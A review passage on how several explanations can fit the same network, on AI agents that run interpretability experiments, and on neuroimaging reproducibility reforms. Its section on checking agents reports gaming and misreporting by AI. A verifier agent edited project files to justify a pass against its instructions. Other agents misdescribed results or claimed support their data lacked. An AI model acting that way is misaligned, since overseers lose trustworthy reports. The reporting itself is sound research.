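| Swap the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

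Every change had the same kind of effect in both. Stander and colleagues had considered one result especially strong evidence: replacing ReLU with an absolute value made the network more confident in the right answers, which the matrix account did not predict. But in the structure that Wu and colleagues found, the part of ReLU that differs from an absolute value cancels out across the neurons, so the replacement doubles the useful signal. Although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results gave it little support.

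### Two pathways that do the same job

The researchers already had all 14,400 inputs, and both algorithms give the right answer on every one, so more data would not have settled the argument about the scores. A stricter threshold would not have helped either, because an explanation with no errors passes any threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a model with two internal parts. The input X is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

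A = X, B = X, output = A or B

Suppose a model outputs X, which is either 0 or 1, and has two interchangeable parts, A and B, each sufficient to produce X. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are always correct, while the empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1, which happens with probability p. Preferring the smallest circuit that is always correct rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

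The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher sets one part to 1 while X is 0, because a circuit that leaves out a part predicts that changing it has no effect.

| Circuit | Error on normal inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | p | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
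| Full model | | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full model throughout, so the preference for the smallest circuit had removed the right answer.

A task is identifiable if one explanation has a lower error than all the others on the questions the researcher asks. If explanations have the same true error, the researcher can break the tie only by asking a different question or narrowing the list of candidates.

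Ordinary ablation can be misleading when two components, A and B, back each other up. Switching off either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Researchers have found such backups in language models and call this the "hydra effect".

### Over 45,000 explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations fit networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

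They searched in two ways, which match the two main approaches in interpretability:

- **Find a circuit, then interpret it.** They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. There were about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
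- **Propose an algorithm, then find it.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a match, they patched those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The totals count the same algorithm in a different place as a separate explanation, so they overstate the disagreement about the algorithm itself. Makou and colleagues showed that different circuits can carry out the same computation. But the algorithm was also uncertain, because both candidates passed every test.

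As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the results don't show how many explanations a language model would have. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

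### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

In the search for XOR, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers who study language models usually allow a step to correspond to a direction in the activations. The general theory, called causal abstraction, allows any mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations. Under this theory, the network implements the algorithm if, for at least one such mapping, changing a step has the same effect in both.

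Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted. Roughly speaking, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from them and look up what the algorithm would have calculated at that point. A random network's activations usually differ between inputs too, so the method can also match an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing.

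Allowing only linear mappings makes the test more informative, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which a perfect match can't confirm on its own. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. A claim that a model implements an algorithm therefore means little unless researchers also specify which mappings they allowed.

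### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have a related problem called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that the person was experiencing a particular mental state, because earlier studies linked that state to that region. Russell Poldrack examined this reasoning in a 2006 paper. The difficulty is that most regions take part in many mental processes. Bayes' rule shows how much the activity reveals:

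P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of experiments that cause fear and 40% of those that don't, and that 20% of all experiments cause fear. If the region is active in an experiment, the chance that the experiment caused fear is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or about 33%. A researcher who considered only the 80% figure would be far too confident that the activity indicated fear.

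Feature labels carry the same risk. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to "capital" in passages about loans, so its activity doesn't show that the model is representing geography. Researchers in both fields can reduce the uncertainty by measuring how often the region or feature is active in other situations.

That remedy does not work for the two-pathway model. A and B have only one function each, and the researcher knows exactly when they are active. But even perfect measurements on every normal input would not show which of them the output depends on.

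### How to choose between explanations that fit

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations. This preference is useful for ruling out mappings that perform the whole computation themselves, but it failed in the two-pathway model. Méloux and colleagues also found that it could not single out one explanation of their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

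An explanation that accounts for facts it was not designed to fit is more credible than one that only fits the facts it was built on. The account by Wu and colleagues covers both earlier patterns, and it also explains why networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The first set can work with five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The second needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons, most of the 128 available.

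The most direct remedy is to test explanations with more kinds of intervention. If at least one permitted explanation is exactly right, these tests can rule out wrong explanations but never the right one. But it is hard to know which interventions to use. Those used on the shuffle networks didn't separate the rival explanations, and 159 explanations of the XOR network passed tests that swapped activations. In a large model, a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs, so a researcher may not know where to look for it.

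A more relaxed view is that several explanations can be acceptable if each serves a purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view but requires researchers to state the purpose and report all the explanations that fit it equally well.

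Even with only two pathways, which explanation is adequate depends on its purpose. Someone predicting the output on normal inputs can use {A}, {B} or {A, B}. Someone who relies on {A} to stop the behaviour will remove A and find that B keeps it going. A is enough to produce the behaviour, but reporting it as "the mechanism" is a false discovery.

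## AI agents that run the tools and write up the results

Telling rival explanations apart takes many experiments, and AI agents can now run them with little supervision. An agent is a language model that can call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and a computer, toolkits already exist, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the model.

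### From one prompt to a report

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that explains the parts of a known circuit (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). A researcher gives it 20 prompts for a task, along with a list of the attention heads and MLP layers in the circuit. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, studies each component separately. It can patch activations, view a head's attention pattern and number the tokens to identify where to intervene. It can also use the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict from them.

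In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests more experiments. When it studied a head that seemed to respond to sentences about giving, it wrote new prompts with other verbs, and then one with a company and a client in place of two people. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

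Zach Goldfine's replication harness, which Neuronpedia announced in April 2026, lets a user replicate a paper with one prompt. In Lin and colleagues' example, the user asks a coding agent to replicate *Geometry of Truth* on a small Qwen model and submit the results to a public repository. The replication can run on a laptop. The harness is also meant to vet the results, but Lin and colleagues were still looking forward to versions that would supply the code behind each replication and compare the results with replications done by hand. Neuronpedia planned to list the harness's replications in its public directory.

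*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can start from just a topic. Separate agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiments, verify the conclusion and revise whatever failed. The verifying agent retests supported conclusions with other methods, datasets or models, which is more than many human users do. But the system repeats the cycle until a conclusion passes or the budget runs out, which gives a false conclusion several chances to pass. If verification passed false conclusions 10% of the time, and each revision were an independent attempt, the chance of a pass within five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

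### Agents find features more reliably than they test them

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as cats, tax filings and Portuguese text. The agents had to find the best feature for each concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2 9B. They wrote their own test sentences, and Tan and colleagues scored the chosen features on texts the agents had not seen, so no feature was judged on the sentences used to select it.

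The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. Tan and colleagues also added each feature's direction to the model's activations to test whether this pushed the output towards the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. In one comparison on Portuguese, the features from four agents had no effect on any of six prompts. An agent's description of what a feature responds to is therefore better evidence than its claim about how the feature affects the output.

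Some agents designed a good test and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but chose a "Portuguese" feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.5) than to the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called this response negligible in its report. In another investigation, Opus 5 correctly rejected a "cat" feature after finding that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter".

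The agents differed greatly in how widely they searched. Claude Sonnet 5 directly tested about 14 candidate features per investigation and Opus 5 about 80, but each submitted only one. If a report describes only the submitted feature, readers can't tell how many others were tested.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents test their explanations, using 84 small transformers whose circuits were known because researchers had trained them to follow simple programs. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses. With the best of four language models, it identified the circuit's overall task in 83% of cases. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. More failures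 came during testing, when the planned experiment did not cover part of the hypothesis or the code crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without a fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, in about 77% of cases. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the model. Such an answer may be correct, but it contains no evidence about the mechanism, and a score for the final answer doesn't show whether the agent found any.

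### Matching the published answer

Haklay and colleagues first evaluated their agent by comparing its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The tasks included identifying the indirect object, completing acronyms and tracking which box holds which object. Another language model, GPT-5, judged which published description each explanation matched. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude wrote its explanation from one fixed batch of results, without running further experiments.

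Part of the reason may be that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the attention heads by number and explained what each one did. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. For the task with the boxes, it could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. A match with the literature can therefore come from memory or a good guess.

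A mismatch between an agent's answer and the published one is also hard to interpret, because the published answer may be incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

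To find out whether the agent used its data at all, they mixed real results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially. The shuffling would have made no difference if the explanations came entirely from memory, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success, although it may have helped at the lower noise levels. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the agent would ever report that fully shuffled data contained no pattern.

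### Swapping heads instead of comparing papers

Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that does not need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. One set of weights in a head (KQ) determines which tokens it reads, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. They swapped each set separately and averaged the effects over 40 prompts:

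distance between two heads = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

The change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is zero if they are identical. The next step is to see whether the agent has put similar heads in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

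s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Simple system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
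| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but were clearly behind the human researchers on most tasks. The comparison with published descriptions had made this gap look smaller. An agent could still match the researchers' score on this measure by recalling their published groups from memory. The measure also evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that put the right heads together but described their function wrongly would receive the same score.

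### Thirty projects and their code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined complete research projects, including the code. It compared ten replications by an agent, ten open-ended projects by an agent on questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten repositories from human researchers' published work.

They built a second agent to check the projects. It compares the plan, code and conclusions, reruns the code, and tries the findings on new examples or another model. It also repeats the experiments in a fresh session without access to the original report. Three of the authors completed the same checklists by hand, with one person per project.

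Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence between the plan, results and conclusions. These rates don't measure how many claims were false. Many of the reproducibility failures were coding problems, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often fixed in the next block of code. A project could also fail for containing redundant code.

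The totals are also higher because the checklist is long. With about ten reproducibility checks, a project that had an 80% chance of passing each one, independently, would have an 89% chance of failing at least one. Bai and colleagues also ran the checking agent three times and counted a failure in any run as a fail, which raises the totals further.

The five consistency checks give a better idea of how often the claims themselves were faulty. The last count in the table is calculated from the average that Bai and colleagues report for all five checks.

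| Requirement | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The report gives error bars or statistical tests | 24 |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 7 |
| The report justifies its choices and conclusions | 7 |
| The effects are large enough to matter | 2 |
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |

Few projects openly contradicted their own results, but those that did could be badly wrong. One agent replicated the indirect-object study and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit. The circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, which means that the circuit alone made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing a random one.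 By contrast, a human-written repository on making models forget concepts lacked the code for two of its experiments, which prevents others from checking those results but doesn't suggest that they are false.

The overall pass rates were 79% for the human repositories, 75% for the agent replications and 76% for the open-ended projects. With ten projects in each group, these differences are too small to show which group was better. The human and agent projects clearly differed only on the check for error bars or statistical tests, which six of the ten human projects and none of the 20 agent projects passed. If passes were equally likely in every group, the chance that all six would fall among the human projects is about 1 in 2,800, so the difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the roughly 19 checks the groups shared. The human projects were published research, though,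 and telling agents to include error bars might remove much of the gap.

### How far to trust the checking agent

The human raters found 87 problems. The checking agent caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. Versions of the agent that could not run the code agreed with the humans only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full version.

In a project on acronyms, the research agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The checking agent used the full dataset and got 0.72. The human rater noticed nothing wrong. But in a project on multilingual instructions, a human found that an effect the report described as general came only from the translation task, which the checking agent missed.

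The 51 extra problems have not all been confirmed as errors. The raters scored the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped write the paper, and each project had only one rater, so disagreement between raters could not be measured. The agent and the humans agreed least about whether code was redundant, which has little to do with whether a claim is true.

The checking agent also had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the edits, but the agent still tended to choose "pass" when a requirement was ambiguous. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure reported with a specific line of code, which a person can easily confirm.

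### Faster claims and faster checks

The human raters took an average of 2.3 hours to check an open-ended agent project, while the checking agent usually took less than 30 minutes. If users produced 100 such projects a week, checking them by hand would take almost six people working full time. The checking agent would need less than 50 hours of computer time, and several copies could work at once.

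Agents can already repeat much published work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. With the three best agents, the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence intervals over 70%. Wang and colleagues gave their system the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, but not the papers or code. Human experts gave its experiments average scores of 83–92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's.

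These results show that agents can often reproduce published findings, though in Kohler and colleagues' study people had already confirmed that the findings were reproducible. A checker must also be able to reject false claims. Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this, using a circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B. Their test included components that looked important but had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 generally recognised these components. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated information it could read from a component as proof that the component mattered, and it wrongly described seven of the ten components.

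Many users skip comparisons with shuffled labels or random networks, but an agent could also write the code for these. The comparisons would still take computing time, but the user would save most of the labour. Researchers could also give agents random networks to explain and measure how often they report a mechanism that does not exist. None of these benchmarks includes that test, so the agents' false positive rate is still unknown.

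The same uncertainty applies to unreported attempts. An agent can save every query and failed hypothesis, which is a more complete record than a person's memory, but it helps readers only if the user publishes it along with the best report. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model used to write explanations can make a systematic error across every feature it analyses.

The people who screen research are already short of time. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in all subjects. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation. The server had received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly one for every four or five papers. Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit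 to how fast people could write papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only those who far exceeded it. These figures cover every field and don't measure how many of the papers are wrong, but they show that production can outgrow the capacity to screen it.

The cap may not be hard to avoid, because it applies to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. A failed replication counts towards the two-submission limit just as a new claim does. A researcher whose agents produce ten careful null results in a month would therefore have to combine them or publish most of them elsewhere.

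## What neuroimaging changed and how well it worked

A cap on submissions limits how many papers people publish but doesn't make those papers more accurate. Neuroscientists mostly tried to improve the studies instead. The table lists their main reforms.

| Reform | Error it targets | What its use depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected thresholds | Chance findings among thousands of voxels | Software, and the rules of some journals |
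| Permutation tests | Wrong assumptions about noise | An option in the software |
| Preregistration and registered reports | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | The researcher, and journals that offer registered reports |
| COBIDAS guidelines | Analysis choices missing from the paper | The researcher and the reviewers |
| BIDS, OpenNeuro and NeuroVault | Results that nobody else can reanalyse | Software for the file format, journals and funders for the sharing |
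| fMRIPrep | Differences in how laboratories prepare scans | Software |
| Larger samples | Imprecise and exaggerated effects | Funders |

### Corrected thresholds and software defaults

Carp, who built the 6,912 pipelines, also surveyed how researchers corrected for multiple tests. Of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% reported no formal correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017 and found that only 4.4% reported uncorrected results.

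The true improvement may be smaller, because the figure depends heavily on which papers a survey includes. Two other surveys, both of leading journals in 2010 and 2011, found uncorrected results in 19% and 6% of papers. Yeung also recorded only the strictest threshold from the main analysis when a paper used several. But Yeung modelled the search on Carp's, so much of the fall between those two surveys is probably real. Bennett and colleagues found uncorrected thresholds in 25–30% of the fMRI articles that six journals published in 2008, and in 80% of the posters at one meeting.

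Many of the corrections were weak. About 70% of the papers in Yeung's survey tested clusters, and 72 of them used a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser, where the standard tests have error rates of 20–40% instead of the intended 5%. Only 17 papers had no correction. Counting only uncorrected papers would therefore miss most of the papers with a high risk of false positives.

Thresholds still varied with the software. Among the 2017 papers that tested clusters, 71% of those using SPM set a threshold of 0.001, SPM's default, or stricter. The share was 23% for FSL, whose default was 0.01. Laboratories choose their own software, so the default may not explain the whole difference. The FSL share had been about 20% in papers from 2010 and 2011, so the specialists' 2014 recommendation of 0.001 clearly did little to change what FSL users did. Most of the 2017 papers came too soon after *Cluster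 failure* to show its effect.

Permutation tests avoid the faulty assumptions about noise. To test whether one group's activity differs from zero, the software flips the sign of some people's results at random. If there is no effect and the noise is symmetric, each person's result is as likely to be positive as negative, so every pattern of signs is equally likely. With ten people, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The software finds the largest cluster under each pattern, or under a random selection of them. The p-value is the share of those patterns whose largest cluster is at least as big as the largest cluster in the original data.

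Eklund and colleagues note that users of all three main packages can now run permutation tests, which work for almost any regression model with independent errors. Yet only eight of the 362 papers in Yeung's survey that corrected their voxel or cluster tests used one. Permutation tests were available as an option or an add-on, while most people already used the older formulas routinely.

Users of those formulas could try to compensate by using a stricter corrected p-value. Eklund and colleagues tested this on FSL with 18,000 analyses of resting scans. Moving from a 5% to a 1% family-wise error rate should have removed 80% of the false positives, but it removed only about 31%.

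### Real effects that strict thresholds miss

Some researchers thought the field's thresholds had become too strict. Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, argued that efforts to reduce false positives had greatly increased missed effects. They thought this favoured research on the senses and movement over research on emotion and complex thought, where effects are often smaller. They proposed a threshold of p < 0.005 in at least ten adjacent voxels. In their simulations, raising the minimum to 20 voxels gave a false discovery rate of 5% with fairly common scanner settings.

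They also argued that false positives get corrected when later studies fail to replicate them. Bennett and colleagues thought missed effects were easier to correct, because a later study can still find them. A false positive is hard to remove, they argued, because journals seldom publish failed replications. Each side relied on later research to correct the kind of error it was willing to accept.

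Later research can't do this well if it has only the significant results to work from. Suppose 1,000 teams each scan 25 people to measure the same effect in one voxel. The true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. If the estimates follow a normal curve, this is what a reviewer who collects the significant results will find:

| Threshold for each voxel | Teams that report the effect | Average size they report |
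|---|---|---|
| None (every team shares its estimate) | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | about 280 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | about 140 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 (Bonferroni for 50,000 voxels) | about 3 | 1.01 |

With the strictest threshold, the effect looks very rare and two and a half times its true size. A looser threshold reduces the distortion but lets in more false positives elsewhere in the brain. Sharing the complete map solves the problem without loosening the threshold, because a team can base its own claims on the corrected results while later researchers combine the other values. When the organisers of the 70-team study pooled complete maps, they found effects that most of the teams had missed.

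Some researchers used the looser threshold without the conditions attached to it. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, examined 225 papers from 2019 to 2022, 152 of which cited Lieberman and Cunningham to justify a threshold. Of these, 44 used a standard correction and 30 used one of the two recommended thresholds. The other 78 used a different combination of p-value and cluster size, and 51 of them gave no reason for the change. None of the 108 papers without a standard correction matched the original simulations in threshold, voxel size and smoothing.

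Yeung selected these papers because they cited one article, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. Fourteen of the 78 also used software to calculate a suitable cluster size for their own data, which is much better than copying a number. But the survey shows that an uncorrected threshold could still get through peer review.

Journals disagreed about what to allow. In 2016, *NeuroImage: Clinical* announced it would no longer consider papers that drew conclusions from uncorrected p-values. The same year, another journal's guidance let researchers consider a more liberal threshold if they were not trying to locate activity precisely, because studies with fewer than 50 people per group usually have limited power. One journal's rule has little effect when researchers can submit the same paper to another.

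### Plans and reporting checklists

A corrected threshold does little to prevent false positives when a researcher tries several pipelines and reports the best one. Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the results whether or not they are significant. That commitment addresses Bennett and colleagues' concern that failed replications go unpublished.

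Preregistration can be slow. The plan for one registered report, *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect*, appeared in 2021, and the version with results followed in 2024. Preregistration also doesn't show which pipeline is right. If all 70 teams had registered their pipelines before analysing the gambling data, none could have chosen one because of the result it gave, but their answers would still have differed.

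Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, and preregistration lets readers see the change. *Do You Match What I Match?*, a 2026 review, covers more than 20 years of studies that used one popular task with emotional faces. The reviewers had planned to examine how the task's design affects brain activity. They reported that the studies varied too much for a meaningful answer, and listed the analyses they had dropped. Readers can check that list only because the plan was registered.

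The reporting guidelines address choices that researchers make but don't report in their papers. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a professional society, set up the Committee on Best Practice in Data Analysis and Sharing (COBIDAS) to write the guidelines. *Can We Standardize Clinical Functional Neuroimaging Procedures?* lists the seven areas they cover: experimental design, image acquisition, preprocessing, statistical modelling, results, data sharing and reproducibility.

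Small omissions can make a result impossible to judge. In Yeung's 2018 survey, 21 of the 270 papers that tested clusters didn't give the cluster-defining threshold, so readers couldn't tell whether the error rate was likely to be near 5% or several times higher. The face-task review was also meant to score how well each study followed an older set of reporting guidelines, but this was abandoned because reporting was too inconsistent to extract the information. Many of those studies were older than COBIDAS, so this is evidence of the problem COBIDAS was meant to solve, but little evidence of whether it worked.

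Following the whole checklist takes effort even for people who support it. *Registered report*, the 2024 version of the memory study, explains that the researchers complied as far as possible, but that full compliance would have required extensive extra work, such as collecting participants' IQ data.

### Shared data and a shared pipeline

A complete report still doesn't let anyone rerun the analysis. Vul and colleagues could ask researchers how they had obtained their high correlations, but could not recalculate them.

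An early attempt to require data sharing failed. According to *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging*, the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began requiring researchers to deposit their scans in a central archive in 2000 and had dropped the rule by 2006. Preparing the data took a lot of work, researchers had little incentive to do it, and there was no standard way to organise the files. In 2018 such requirements were still rare among neuroimaging journals.

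The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) addressed the last of these obstacles. It specifies how to name and arrange the files from a scanning study and how to record details such as the timing of the task, so a program can find what it needs in any BIDS dataset. *BIDS apps* (Gorgolewski, Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues, 2017) presented a collection of analysis programs that accept this format, which gave researchers a practical reason to adopt it. Once the files are in order, uploading them takes little more effort. OpenNeuro hosts raw datasets, and NeuroVault hosts statistical maps, including unthresholded ones.

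The dispute over cluster tests shows how sharing data and code can help. Eklund and colleagues used public scans and published their processing scripts. Four other groups, including some of their critics, then reproduced and extended parts of the work with the same scans. The two sides still disagreed about how to interpret the errors, but each could check the other's calculations.

fMRIPrep, a free program that also reads BIDS data, standardises the early steps of an analysis. It corrects for head movement, aligns each brain with a standard template and produces a visual report so that users can spot failures. It leaves later steps, including the statistical tests, to the user. A laboratory that adopts it no longer has to make dozens of small decisions, and can't adjust them one at a time until a result appears.

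Preprocessing scans with fMRIPrep doesn't remove the decisions that come afterwards. In the 70-team study, teams could use scans already processed with fMRIPrep or do their own preprocessing, and this choice had no detectable effect on how often they answered yes. They still had to choose a statistical model, a threshold and the boundaries of each brain region.

If a shared pipeline settled all these choices, laboratories would agree more often, but they could all make the same mistake. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calculates that when researchers smooth, or blur, a scan with a filter twice as wide as a voxel, over 90% of the signal at any point comes from its neighbours. Smoothing can merge two separate spots of activity into one, with a peak between them where there was no activity. If every laboratory used the same filter, their maps would match more closely, but the peak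 would be in the same wrong place on all of them. Standard settings can also suit some data better than others. Eklund and colleagues, for example, had to retrain the cleaning software for the Oulu scans.

This may be why neuroscientists have not settled on one pipeline for everything. Datasets such as HCP Multi-Pipeline let them compare many instead.

### How many people a study needs

None of these reforms helps much if a study is too small to measure the effect, which turned out to be a severe problem for research linking differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In a carefully cleaned sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain measure and a behavioural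 one was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated was 0.16.

These are tiny compared with the correlations of 0.8 and above that started the argument about circular analysis. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed to detect a correlation r is roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. A correlation of 0.6 needs about 22 people, which is close to the size of a typical fMRI study. A correlation of 0.06 needs about 2,200. With a Bonferroni correction for all the brain measures, Marek and colleagues put the figure at 9,500.

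In a sample of 25, chance can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two teams studying the same real relationship could reach opposite conclusions. Marek and colleagues found that significant results replicated about 5% of the time in samples of fewer than 500 people and 25% in samples of almost 2,000.

Correcting for multiple tests made replication less likely. Effects that pass a strict threshold in a small sample tend to be exaggerated, so a second study will usually find a smaller effect and miss the threshold. The correction is still needed, but it can't make up for a sample that is too small.

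The sample sizes in Marek and colleagues' title may be too low. They estimated power by drawing new samples from one large sample, treating it as the whole population. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, applied the same method to random numbers simulating 1,000 people and 1,225 brain measures unrelated to behaviour. At the 5% level, a chance finding should be significant again in 5% of new samples. The method, another form of circular analysis, gave 63% because the redrawn samples contained the same people and therefore the same chance patterns.

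The bias largely disappears when the redrawn sample is no more than a tenth the size of the original. Marek and colleagues estimated 68% power for samples of 3,928 drawn from 3,928 children, but only about 1% for samples of 4,000 drawn from 32,572 adults in the UK Biobank. Burns and colleagues consider the 1% estimate more realistic and conclude that studies testing each brain measure separately need tens of thousands of people.

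Other methods can work with fewer people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, combined many brain connections into a single prediction for each person. They used cross-validation, in which researchers train a model on part of the data, test it on the rest and rotate the parts. With 75 to 500 people, they could replicate predictions for five of the six traits they tried, one of which was age.

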